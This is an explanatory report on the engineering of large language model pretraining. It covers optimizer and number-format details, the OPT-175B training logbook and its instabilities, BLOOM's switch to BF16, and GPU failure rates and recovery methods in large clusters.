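# Tacit Engineering Knowledge and Failures in Large-Scale Pretraining

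## What happens during a large pretraining run?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers pretrain models on clusters of hundreds to tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), which work in sync for weeks.

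Over those weeks, GPUs break, training becomes unstable, and occasionally a fault spoils the results without stopping the run. Much of the skill of pretraining is handling these problems, which are hard to understand without knowing what a normal run looks like. Llama 3 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published its settings in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes current practice. This report by the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi covers six open models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters.

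### One training step

Training proceeds in steps, and Llama 3 405B took a little over a million. Each step begins with a batch of text. For most of Meta's run, a batch held about 16 million tokens, in 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens each. In the forward pass, the model assigns each of the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, at each position in every sequence.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and training is meant to reduce it. At each position, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the loss for a step is the average over the batch. A model that has learned nothing and gives equal probability to each of 128,000 tokens has a loss of ln 128,000, or about 11.8. A benchmark log published by the GPU maker NVIDIA for the Llama 405B architecture shows a loss close to this, 11.70,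 after 50 steps. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* finished pretraining with a loss of about 0.98, which corresponds to a typical probability of roughly 38 percent for the correct token.

The backward pass then works from the last layer of the network to the first, computing the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. An algorithm called the optimizer slightly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch.

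Batch size is one of the hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before or during training. A small batch gives a noisy gradient, while a very large one gives an accurate gradient but the model learns less from each token. Meta began with 4 million tokens per batch for stability and doubled the batch size twice for efficiency, the second time after 2.87 trillion tokens.

### The Adam update

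The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. This works poorly when gradients are noisy and differ in scale from one parameter to the next. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed the remedy on which both Meta and the K2-Horizon team rely, in a variant called AdamW that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. For each parameter w with gradient g, Adam keeps two running averages:

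m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m averages recent gradients and v averages their squares. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, α is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a parameter's gradient stays steady, m̂ and √v̂ are about equal in size and the parameter moves by about α, whether the gradient is 0.01 or 10. If the gradient keeps flipping sign, m̂ stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves. The learning rate therefore roughly limits how far any parameter moves in one step.

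An update can exceed this ceiling, depending on the two β settings. Suppose a parameter's gradient becomes nonzero after a long time at zero. With Kingma and Ba's defaults, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the parameter's first update is about 3.2 times the learning rate, because v averages over many past steps and so rises slowly. With β₂ = 0.95, the value in *K2-Horizon*, the same update is less than half the learning rate.

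Too low a learning rate wastes compute, and too high a rate ruins the run. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) shows why, using a bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent. With learning rate α, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αh in a direction where the bowl has curvature h. If αh is 0.5, the error halves. If αh is 2.1, each step overshoots the bottom and lands 10 percent further away on the other side, so after 100 steps the error has grown almost 14,000-fold. A real network has a vast number of directions, and their curvature changes during training, so engineers find the limit by trial. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture at a supercomputing school, advises trying a range of rates in short runs and picking one just below the point where the loss diverges. The K2-Horizon team swept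 rates on small models and extrapolated, having found that the best rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the parameter count, so a model four times as large needs about half the rate.

During warmup, engineers raise the learning rate from near zero to its peak. Meta's run reached a peak of 0.00008 over 8,000 steps, then gradually lowered the rate to a hundredth of that. The K2-Horizon team warmed up its largest model over 4,500 steps and then held the rate constant. Warmup is standard practice, but how long it should last is less settled. Topollai and Choromanska found that the shortest warmup that avoids failure gets longer as the learning rate and model size increase, and as batches get smaller. The warmup that gives the lowest final loss can be far longer than this minimum. Their best run with a 350-million-parameter model spent 40,000 of its 128,000 steps warming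 up. They offer a formula, fitted on short runs, to replace what they call a largely heuristic choice. But the models in that comparison were at most about a thousandth the size of Llama 3 405B, so a team training a frontier model would be extrapolating a long way.

Gradient clipping limits the effect of a single bad batch. The software treats the gradients of all parameters as one long vector and computes its length, the gradient norm. If the norm exceeds a threshold, commonly 1.0, the software shrinks the vector to that length without changing its direction. Adam would cancel out the effect of scaling every gradient by the same factor, so clipping helps by keeping rare, unusually large gradients from dominating Adam's two running averages. In *K2-Horizon*, clipping occurred on about 1.5 percent of steps in the first phase of the largest run and 0.5 percent in the second.

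### Number formats and memory

Computers store the numbers in these formulas with limited precision. The 32-bit format, FP32, takes four bytes and keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Two 16-bit formats take half the space, and GPUs process them much faster. FP16 keeps about three digits but overflows above 65,504. BF16 covers the same wide range as FP32 but keeps only two or three digits.

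That coarseness matters for training because updates are tiny. Near 0.05, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00024 apart, so if a weight of that size received an update of 0.00008, equal to Meta's peak learning rate, rounding would erase it. The usual solution is mixed precision, in which the forward and backward passes run in BF16 while the optimizer applies its updates to a master copy of the weights in FP32. Meta also added up gradients in FP32. Its engineers found and fixed several numerical problems by comparing loss curves across different ways of dividing the work between GPUs, which should have made no difference to the result.

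A training run keeps several values in memory for each parameter. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to distributed training from the AI company Hugging Face, lists two bytes for the BF16 weight, two for its gradient, four for the master copy of the weight and eight for Adam's two averages. At 16 bytes each, 405 billion parameters need 6,480 gigabytes, and FP32 gradients raise the total to 8,100. Storing that larger total takes about a hundred of the H100 GPUs that Meta used, which hold 80 gigabytes each. The intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass needs again, take additional memory.

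### Splitting the work across GPUs

Engineers therefore divide both the model and the batch, and they usually combine several methods.

- Data parallelism runs several copies of the model, each on its own slice of the batch. The copies average their gradients, so that all of them make the same update.
- Tensor parallelism cuts individual weight matrices into pieces, and each GPU computes its part of every layer. The GPUs must exchange results inside each layer, so engineers usually confine the method to one node, a server that typically holds eight GPUs with fast links between them.
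- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs and passes small portions of the batch down the line. Some GPUs sit idle while the line fills and empties.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, the "experts". The experts sit on different GPUs, and tokens travel to whichever ones they need.

Meta used tensor parallelism across 8 GPUs and pipeline parallelism across 16 stages for the main part of its run, so each copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs. It ran 128 copies in parallel, using all 16,384 GPUs. Meta didn't need to distribute experts because it had chosen a dense model to make training more stable. The K2-Horizon team trained a mixture-of-experts model and left out pipeline parallelism, because earlier work had convinced it that the idle time outweighed the memory savings at its scale.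 The best layout depends on the network, the batch size and the spare memory, and Meta built its own tools for estimating memory use and speed to help find it.

Training is synchronous in all these layouts. Every copy must start the next step with identical weights, so no copy can make its update until the gradients from all the others have arrived. A step therefore takes as long as its slowest participant. On Meta's cluster a step lasted about six seconds, going by the figures below. One GPU that delayed a step by a second would keep the other 16,383 waiting for that second, which would waste about four and a half GPU-hours on every step until somebody found it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes such stragglers as hard to detect because they look like working hardware with slow communications. A GPU that stops altogether may force the whole job to restart, and hardware interruptions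 are routine on a cluster of this size.

### What a checkpoint contains

Training can resume after such interruptions from checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run. Foreman lists what a checkpoint needs to contain: the FP32 master weights, the optimizer's state (about twice the size of the weights, since Adam keeps two averages per parameter), the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step number, the state of the random-number generators and the position in the training data. A resumed run would repeat or skip some text without the data position, and Adam would have to rebuild its averages from scratch without the optimizer's state. The K2-Horizon team once discarded that state on purpose when it switched its largest model to a new data mix, then warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps to help the model settle.

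Checkpoints are large. One from Foreman's 20-billion-parameter model was 232 gigabytes, and saving it in the straightforward way halted training for about 24 seconds. At the same 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of Llama 3 405B would be nearly 5 terabytes. Saving more often takes more time and storage but reduces the work lost in a crash. The K2-Horizon team saved about every 250 steps.

### How long a run takes

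A short formula estimates the computation a run requires. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) therefore puts the total at about six operations per parameter per token. The estimate leaves out the computation per token that grows with the length of the text, which is a small share of the total for a model as wide as Llama 3 405B at 8,192 tokens.

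Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ in total, which matches the figure Meta reports. Meta measured about 400 trillion operations per second on each of 16,384 GPUs, or 6.6 × 10¹⁸ per second for the cluster. At that rate, the training would take 5.8 million seconds, or about 67 days.

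Reaching 400 trillion operations per second on each GPU is itself an achievement. NVIDIA gives the H100 a theoretical peak of 989 trillion in BF16, so Meta got about 41 percent of that. Communication, memory traffic and waiting took much of the rest. At this scale, even a further 5 percent drop in speed would have added three and a half days to the run, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours.

The estimate is also somewhat low. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, which would be about 78 days on 16,384 GPUs. Interruptions, which the formula doesn't account for, probably explain part of the difference, as does a slower stage late in the run, when Meta trained on much longer sequences.

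Anyone can look up the Adam equations, the memory arithmetic and Meta's settings, but the knowledge needed to coordinate the GPUs is harder to find. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* describes it as "spread around in a series of disconnected papers and often private codebases". Some of it may be tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but have not written down or could not fully write down. Foreman told his audience that a run has to be babysat for weeks, not just started. It is an open question which parts of that work a team can learn from documents and which it can learn only by doing.

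## What did Meta's OPT-175B logbook record?

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Few outsiders knew much about what went wrong in training runs of that size. Meta's *Democratizing access to large scale language models with OPT 175B* announced that the company was also publishing its engineers' working notes, including a 114-page logbook. The engineers wrote the entries before they knew how things would turn out, so the logbook preserves false leads that a technical report usually leaves out.

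*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) covers the difficulties of training the model in about a page. Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, described them at greater length in two talks. Teague's *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022) contains unofficial minutes of the first, given at a machine-learning workshop in December 2022. Fu's *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (2023) announced the second, given at Stanford University in March 2023, in which Zhang went through the run attempt by attempt.

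### Five engineers, three months

Meta gave a core team of five engineers about three months with 1,024 A100 GPUs, the NVIDIA model that preceded the H100. Colleagues helped, but the team had no dedicated operations staff apart from the cloud provider's support. The team planned to train on 300 billion tokens, which it calculated would take 33 days if nothing failed. That left about two months for everything else, including benchmarking the finished model before the end of 2021.

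The team spent October on ten false starts. It began with settings from other projects in its laboratory, didn't like the results, and moved step by step towards those published for GPT-3 and for Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training large models. Partway through, the engineers found that a bug in their tensor-parallelism code had caused incorrect computations, which made some of their hyperparameter comparisons worthless. They also found that a processing error had put extra escape characters into the training data, and that the loss had been falling partly because the model was getting better at predicting those characters.

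Run 11, in early November, was the first serious attempt at the full model. The engineers chose a peak learning rate of 0.0003, five times the rate for GPT-3, and the run became unstable within a few hundred steps. They cut the rate to a quarter of that, then tightened gradient clipping from 2.5 to 1.5 and later to 1.0. When the gradient norm kept spiking, they tried skipping every batch that pushed it above 1.0, which didn't help much. Next they changed the data, the weight decay and one of Adam's averaging constants all at once, then reversed some of those changes and turned clipping off and on again.

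By the tenth restart, the engineers suspected their number format, FP16, whose largest value is 65,504. A calculation can exceed that limit partway through even when its final result would fit. For example, if a program multiplies two matrices and then scales down the product, the product may overflow before it is scaled. The engineers instead scaled each matrix by the square root of the factor before multiplying, which gives the same result with smaller numbers along the way. They also replaced GELU, the function each layer applied to its intermediate values, with the simpler ReLU. A common formula for GELU cubes its input, and an input of 41 is large enough for the cube to overflow FP16.

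After these changes the run kept going, but the engineers couldn't tell whether the model was learning anything. With at least 33 days of training still ahead and little of the year left, they abandoned the run in mid-November. For run 12 they copied GPT-3 and Megatron-LM as closely as they could, removing several refinements they had added to run 11. They had some evidence that other teams had succeeded with the published settings, and little that run 11's could work. One important difference remained, a peak learning rate of 0.00012, twice that of GPT-3.

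Run 12 became OPT-175B. The engineers numbered its restarts 12.01, 12.02 and so on, and they passed 12.50 before the end.

### Over a hundred replaced machines

Equipment problems caused most of the first fifteen restarts. GPUs dropped out of the cluster, NVIDIA's software returned errors, and twice the job hung. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, quotes typical entries such as "We need to swap out 68" and "Node failure at ~1950 steps". The engineers reminded each other that idle nodes cost $2,500 an hour, or about $2.50 per GPU.

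Zhang and colleagues report that hardware failures over two months led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 hosts. For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty hosts, took those out of service and resumed from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that there were 70 or more automatic restarts. They got this figure by subtracting the manual restarts from the number of hosts replaced, which assumes about one bad host per restart. If the engineers sometimes removed several hosts at once, the true number is lower.

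Taken at face value, the figures mean a hardware restart about every 14 hours. The job ran on 992 GPUs in 124 nodes, so the team replaced nearly as many machines as the job used at any one time. The run stopped even more often at its worst. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites over 40 interruptions in one two-week period, a count that includes infrastructure and other external causes as well as hardware.

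In their final update, the engineers put the total computation at 4.3 × 10²³ operations. Zhang and colleagues report a speed of up to 147 trillion operations per second on each GPU. At that speed, 992 GPUs would need about 34 days, close to the planned 33. Training ran for 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, although Zhang has given its length as 56 days. If 33 days were useful, the job's uptime was between 52 and 59 percent, depending on which length is used.

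That range is approximate because it counts steps the team later discarded in a rollback as downtime, even though the GPUs were busy. It is also based on the cluster always running at its best speed, so the GPUs were probably working for more of the time than the range suggests. The 63 days also include time before run 12 started. If the count began in mid-November, 33 useful days would be a little over 60 percent of the period.

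The survey gives a worse figure, with 56 percent of the time lost to failures. The difference may come from different ways of counting operations. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 25 days of ideal training, which is about 45 percent of 56 days. The engineers' own total implies about eight operations per parameter per token, which gives 33 days. The count would be that high if the GPUs discarded the intermediate results of the forward pass to save memory and recomputed them for the backward pass. Recomputing them would have taken GPU time, so 33 days is the better basis for estimating how long the cluster was running.

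Either way, the cluster was not advancing the model for a large part of two months. Meta later reported more than 90 percent effective training time for Llama 3 405B, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 95 to 97 percent for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

### How a loss scale works

The instabilities in run 12 centred on the loss scale, a number engineers need when they train in FP16. The OPT paper calls it the "loss scalar".

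FP16 has trouble with small numbers as well as large ones. Its smallest positive value is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero and contributes nothing to the parameter's update. This is called underflow, and it affects many gradients in a large model.

The remedy is to multiply the loss by a large number, such as 1,024, before the backward pass. Every gradient is then 1,024 times larger, and the one that would have vanished becomes about 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can hold. Before the optimizer uses the gradients, the software divides them by 1,024 in a more precise format. Apart from rounding, scaling doesn't change the update.

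But if the scale is too large, the biggest gradients overflow. A gradient of 100 becomes 102,400, which is out of range. When a gradient overflows, the software skips that step's update and lowers the scale, typically by half. At 512, the gradient of 100 becomes 51,200 and fits. After a long stretch without an overflow, the software raises the scale again.

In a healthy run, the loss scale moves up and down well above 1. If it keeps falling, the backward pass is producing larger and larger numbers. At a scale of exactly 1, the software no longer enlarges the gradients, so an overflow means that some number has passed 65,504 without scaling. For comparison, clipping at 1.0 limits the combined length of all 175 billion gradients to 1. Below 1, the software shrinks gradients that were already too small, so many become zero. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a report on a family of models from the chip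 maker Cerebras, describes a feedback loop in which underflow leaves weights with missing or erratic gradients, which disturb the scale further.

### Divergence and repair

Zhang and colleagues noticed that OPT-175B's loss tended to diverge at the same time as the loss scale crashed towards zero and the final layer's activations grew sharply. Activations are the numbers each layer passes to the next, and the team tracked their overall size with a single norm.

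The link comes partly from how gradients are computed. A weight's gradient is its incoming activation multiplied by the error signal passed back to it, so larger activations tend to produce larger gradients, which overflow and lower the loss scale. This doesn't explain why the activations grew, and the paper reports only a correlation.

The correlation still helped the engineers decide how far back to restart. The latest checkpoint before a divergence might already contain the problem, even if the loss still looked normal. They looked for a checkpoint where the loss scale was still at least 1.0 and from which the activation norm would fall after the restart instead of growing without limit. They then lowered the learning rate and resumed training, which, according to the paper, let the job recover and continue.

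Zhang's Stanford talk shows how this worked in practice. In the restarts after 12.41, the engineers changed the learning rate again and again:

| Restart | Change to the learning rate (units of 0.00001) |
|---|---|
| 12.42 | From 9 to 6, to match GPT-3 |
| 12.44 | Down to 5.4 |
| 12.46 | Down to 4 |
| 12.51 | Up to 6, then down to 4.5 |
| 12.53 | Down to 3 |

The engineers started run 12 at twice GPT-3's peak learning rate, lowered it to GPT-3's peak after about forty restarts, and ended at half that peak. They raised the rate at 12.51, evidently because a deadline was approaching and they thought they had given up too much speed, but they soon reversed the increase. They had no formula for judging whether a rate was too low or too high.

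The team tried several other changes mid-run, with mixed results. Early in run 12 they lowered the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3, which Zhang and colleagues say helped stability. Resetting the loss scale after a crash helped the run recover from some divergences but not all, which makes sense if the falling scale was often a symptom of growing activations. Moving to a newer version of Megatron reduced pressure on the activation norms and sped up training. The team presumably wanted the newer version for ordinary reasons too, so its effect on stability may have been partly luck.

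The least successful change was switching optimizers. The engineers suspected Adam and wanted to try plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't adapt the step to each parameter. They tried to make Adam behave like SGD instead of installing a new optimizer in the middle of a run. The constant ε in Adam's formula is normally tiny. Setting it to 100 makes it much larger than √v̂, the term it is added to, so Adam divides every parameter's update by about the same number. Multiplying the learning rate by 100 cancels that division, and setting β₁ to zero removes the running average of gradients, which leaves SGD.

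In six restarts, 12.35 to 12.40, the engineers tried to imitate SGD by setting the optimizer's β₁ to zero. They then discovered that β₁ had never changed to zero, which invalidated the results. They tried real SGD in 12.41 and saw no improvement, but a bug had disabled weight decay, and Zhang thought the learning rate was probably too low.

A rough calculation supports that last suspicion. With clipping at 0.3 and 175 billion parameters, the typical gradient of a single parameter is at most about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Adam would still move the parameter by roughly the learning rate, while SGD at the same rate would move it about a million times less. The paper mentions the episode only in a parenthesis, which says that optimization "plateaued quickly" before the team went back to AdamW. The talk makes clear that the engineers never gave SGD a fair test, but someone who read only the paper could take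 the plateau as a finding about SGD.

### What a manual could have told them

Much of the lost time came from mistakes that a good checklist would now prevent. Engineers can test parallel code by comparing its output with that of a simple version on one GPU, and *Infrastructure and platforms for training* uses the OPT bug to teach this test. Printing the optimizer's actual settings at launch would have exposed the unchanged β₁ immediately. Dealing with broken nodes has also become routine. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a scheduler that makes each GPU multiply two tensors (arrays of numbers) before a job starts. If the test fails, the scheduler sets the node aside and moves the job elsewhere, so the team could let its jobs restart automatically.

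Keeping spare nodes is another lesson that is easy to write down. The OPT team realised during run 11 that it needed to hold some GPUs in reserve. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which covers the training of an open 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, describes four spare nodes that the team used to replace failed nodes immediately.

The rule for recovering from a divergence is also simple: return to a checkpoint from before the warning signs and lower the learning rate. But the team had to guess how much to lower it, how long to wait before stepping in, and when to risk raising it again. According to Teague's minutes, the team had no formal process for experiments and settled most decisions by debate. A proper comparison would have required running the 175-billion-parameter model twice with one setting changed, and the team didn't have the GPUs or the time. A smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters,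 did help the team find and drop parts of its dataset that caused gradient spikes. But many of the later problems were hard to reproduce at small scale, and a 66-billion-parameter version turned out to be less stable than the full model.

This makes the logbook a better record of decisions than of causes. When the engineers changed three settings and the run survived, they couldn't tell which change had kept it going, and readers of the logbook can't either. At Stanford, someone asked Zhang how to tell whether an error came from a bug, a bad setting or a hardware fault. Zhang had no general method beyond trial and error, and expected some of the team's experience with the A100 to be of little use on the next generation of GPUs.

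### BLOOM and the end of the loss scale

BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, is a good comparison because its engineers also kept public chronicles and started training only two months after OPT-175B finished. BigScience (2022), the open research collaboration behind it, began the run on 11 March 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and expected it to take three to four months. The team trained on 384 A100s and kept another 32 in reserve. A script checked every hour that the job was running or waiting to run.

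BLOOM lost one or two GPUs a week, according to the survey. OPT-175B had roughly twelve hardware restarts a week on about two and a half times as many GPUs, so its rate per GPU was around three times higher. However, the two projects counted different things, and the OPT figure depends on the paper's estimate of automatic restarts.

The bigger difference was when each team met its numerical problems. BigScience had already trained a 104-billion-parameter model to learn "how to deal with training instabilities", according to its notes, and had even made the network unusually wide. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that these experiments, in FP16 on older V100 GPUs, diverged beyond recovery. The team suspected overflow. For the final run, it used A100s, which supported BF16, a format with a much wider range. It switched to BF16, and the instability went away. The model's shape and the GPU type also changed,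 so this wasn't a controlled test of BF16, but the result agreed with what other teams had seen.

The OPT team's A100s also supported BF16, and Teague's minutes describe the failure to use it as an oversight. Descriptions of the format had been public since at least 2019, so the engineers could have looked up the most useful single fix for their run, but no one on the team knew that it mattered.

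BF16 makes the loss scale unnecessary, because gradients that would vanish in FP16 stay within its range. This also removes the need to reset the scale, search for checkpoints with a healthy loss scale, or use many of the overflow tricks from run 11. The Cerebras team came to the same view independently. It found that loss scaling alone couldn't keep models above roughly 1.3 billion parameters stable, and used BF16 for all the models it released.

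Even so, another team relearned two of OPT's lessons about two years after Meta published them. *GeoGalactica* (2024), a report on a language model for geoscience, describes how its team started in FP16, struggled, decided that the format was the root cause and switched to 32-bit numbers. The gradients and loss still fluctuated when the learning rate rose to 0.0001, and the engineers concluded that a tenth of that might be appropriate.

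FP16 is more precise than BF16, and some researchers want to return to it for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports much more stable training after a switch from BF16 to FP16, but *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that FP16 runs collapsed in much the same way as BF16 runs. Neither result supports returning to FP16 for pretraining.

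Loss spikes still occur in BF16 training, and engineers still use some of the fixes the OPT team tried under pressure, such as skipping bad batches, which did little for run 11. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested batch skipping on a model with 162 million parameters and found that it only postponed the spikes. This suggests that the spikes came from the state of the model and optimizer rather than from the data.

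## How often does the hardware fail, and how does a run recover?

OPT-175B ran on 992 GPUs and needed a hardware restart about every 14 hours. Llama 3 405B ran on up to 16,384 GPUs and was interrupted 466 times during 54 days of pretraining. Meta had planned 47 of the interruptions, for maintenance or to change the configuration or the data, and the other 419 were unexpected. Only three needed significant manual work.

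The run still spent more than 90 percent of its 54 days on useful training, so the 466 interruptions took up less than about 130 hours in total. That is at most 17 minutes per interruption on average, including any work the run had to repeat.

### What broke

Meta's published list of causes attributes 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and gives this as 30.1 percent, but it is 35.3 percent. The percentage is probably wrong rather than the count, because the counts add up to exactly 419 while the printed percentages add up to only about 95. The same mistake seems to have carried over into Meta's statement that GPU problems caused 58.7 percent of the unexpected interruptions. The counts put the total at 268, or 64 percent.

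The table below compares the corrected shares with those that *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reports for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

| Cause | Llama 3 405B | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) |
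| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 42 (6.2%) |
| GPU on-chip memory | 19 (4.5%) | 8 (1.2%) |
| GPU system processor | 17 (4.1%) | not listed |
| Communication timeout | 7 (1.7%) | 61 (9.0%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%) |
| PCIe device | not listed | 122 (18.0%) |
| Everything else | 29 (6.9%) | 119 (17.6%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

High-bandwidth memory sits beside the GPU's processor and holds the weights and intermediate results. PCIe connects components inside a server. A communication timeout means that a group of GPUs didn't finish exchanging data in time, which can have many causes.

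Meta attributed about 78 percent of the interruptions in each job to hardware, but the mix of failing parts changed, so experience from Llama 3 was no longer a reliable guide to which parts to suspect. Faulty GPUs went from the most common cause to the fourth after Meta dealt with specific faults and began aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Memory became the most common cause, followed by PCIe devices. Solid-state drives also failed more often because a firmware bug prevented some of them from accepting new data.

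Heat also causes failures. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of 4,704 A100s at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes training jobs that kept the GPUs so busy that the server room warmed by about 5°C. GPUs overheated, and their memory and the links between them failed. Most of these jobs ran in July 2023, which was unusually hot. Better cooling made such failures much rarer.

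### How failures scale with the number of GPUs

Fifty-four days is 1,296 hours, so Llama 3 had an unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours. On 16,384 GPUs, that is one per 50,700 GPU-hours. A single GPU, together with its share of the server and the network, would run for nearly six years before it interrupted anything. But in synchronous training any one GPU can stop all the others. If GPUs fail independently and at a steady rate, N of them fail N times as often as one:

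time between failures ≈ 50,700 hours / N

This gives about two days for 1,024 GPUs, 30 minutes for 100,000 and 3 minutes for a million.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2025) tested the rule on 11 months of data from two Meta research clusters with a combined 24,000 A100s. The time between failures shrank in proportion to the number of GPUs, most consistently for jobs with 32 or more, up to the largest jobs of about 4,000. The paper's figure of 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-GPU jobs doesn't fit, because its own failure rate for the less reliable cluster implies about 29 hours, and it reports around 10 hours for jobs four times that size.

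The rule is more reliable than its constant, the failure rate per node, which varies between clusters and jobs. The two research clusters had 6.50 and 2.34 failures per thousand node-days (a node-day is one node running for one day). Llama 3 had about 3.8, and the later 32,000-GPU job had 2.3. At the highest of these rates, a job the size of Llama 3 would fail every 1.8 hours instead of every 3.1.

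Some of the difference comes from what each team counts as a failure. Kokolis and colleagues count one when a node dies, or when a job fails and an automatic health check has flagged a serious hardware problem at about the same time, so a crash caused by a bug in training code doesn't count. Meta's Llama 3 total includes 54 software bugs, and without them its rate would be about 3.3. New health checks also raise the count, because they reveal faults that engineers previously couldn't see. The rate on the less reliable research cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 within a year, as a driver bug, a new file system check and a few nodes with bad network links each raised it in turn.

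*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much broader definition. It lists about 55,000 incidents in three months, across 778,135 jobs of all sizes. These include full disks, and 17 percent are restarts that engineers made on purpose to change code or data. The paper also states that Llama 3 had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. It gets that figure by dividing 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones and software bugs.

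Hardware's share of failures also depends on whether a study counts jobs or GPU time. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, infrastructure faults caused only 11 percent of job failures, but the jobs they stopped had used 82 percent of the GPU time of all failed jobs. Most other failures were programming mistakes that ended small jobs within about a minute. Hardware faults stopped the long pretraining jobs, often after many hours.

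A team planning a bigger cluster can therefore predict how its failure rate will grow, but it needs to measure the starting rate itself. An error in that rate can change the conclusions a lot. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* assumes a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, but the rate it gives for Meta's 32,000-GPU job implies one about every 50 minutes. The 18-minute figure may come from the less reliable research cluster, whose rate predicts almost exactly that number, although the paper also attributes it to production data.

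### From a fault to the next training step

After a failure, the operators or their software have to notice it, find the faulty part, replace the node, reload a checkpoint and resume training. Noticing is quick when the hardware reports an error. At ByteDance, it typically takes about a minute, and locating the fault takes another 2 to 15 minutes.

Replacing a node is quick only if a healthy spare is available. At Meta, requesting new machines from the cluster's scheduler could take up to five minutes, so operators keep spares. ByteDance installs the software on its spares in advance, tests them and leaves them in a low-power sleep. It calculates how many it needs from the daily failure rate of a single machine, treating failures as independent, and keeps enough spares to cover the failures on 99 percent of days. For a cluster with Llama 3's size and failure rate, this method gives about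 15 spare nodes for 2,048 in use, or less than 1 percent, assuming that every interruption takes a node out of service. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Alibaba keeps a larger reserve, 6 percent of its GPUs.

Checkpoints usually go to remote storage, which can be slow to write to and read from. In-memory checkpoints avoid this delay. ByteDance's system copies each GPU's part of the model and optimizer state into the main memory of another server when the training job isn't using the network. It can do this on every step using less than 0.9 percent of the training time, so a failure loses little more than the step in progress. The copy goes to a server outside the GPU's parallel groups because the system sometimes removes a whole group at once, which would otherwise remove the backup too.

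Starting again also takes time. Lao and colleagues obtained average restart times for 8,192-GPU jobs from a large cloud provider whose recovery was already automatic:

| Stage of the restart | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Stop the job and clean up | 0.52 |
| Allocate the nodes | 1.50 |
| Load the checkpoint | 1.56 |
| Set up communication between GPUs | 1.09 |
| Warm up | 1.80 |
| Total | 6.47 |

During the warm-up, the software reserves GPU memory, compiles code and starts loading data. All 8,192 GPUs go through these stages even if only one node has changed. In Lao and colleagues' system, a spare node warms up in advance by running practice steps on its own, using recorded data in place of messages from the other nodes. When a node fails, the spare joins the job and the remaining nodes keep most of their setup. On 1,024 GPUs, this reduced downtime to about 20 seconds.

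### Why diagnosis becomes the bottleneck

In-memory checkpoints and warm spares shorten every stage of recovery except finding the fault. Wang (2026) argues in *SCOUT* that diagnosis then becomes the bottleneck, since the software can't replace a broken node until it has been identified. Wang cites a production study in which finding a faulty machine by hand took more than half an hour on average, and sometimes days.

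Restarting a failed job without diagnosing the failure is risky. Kokolis and colleagues describe a 1,024-GPU job that lost a node and then restarted itself 35 times. Each restart pushed lower-priority jobs off the cluster, for a total of 548 preemptions.

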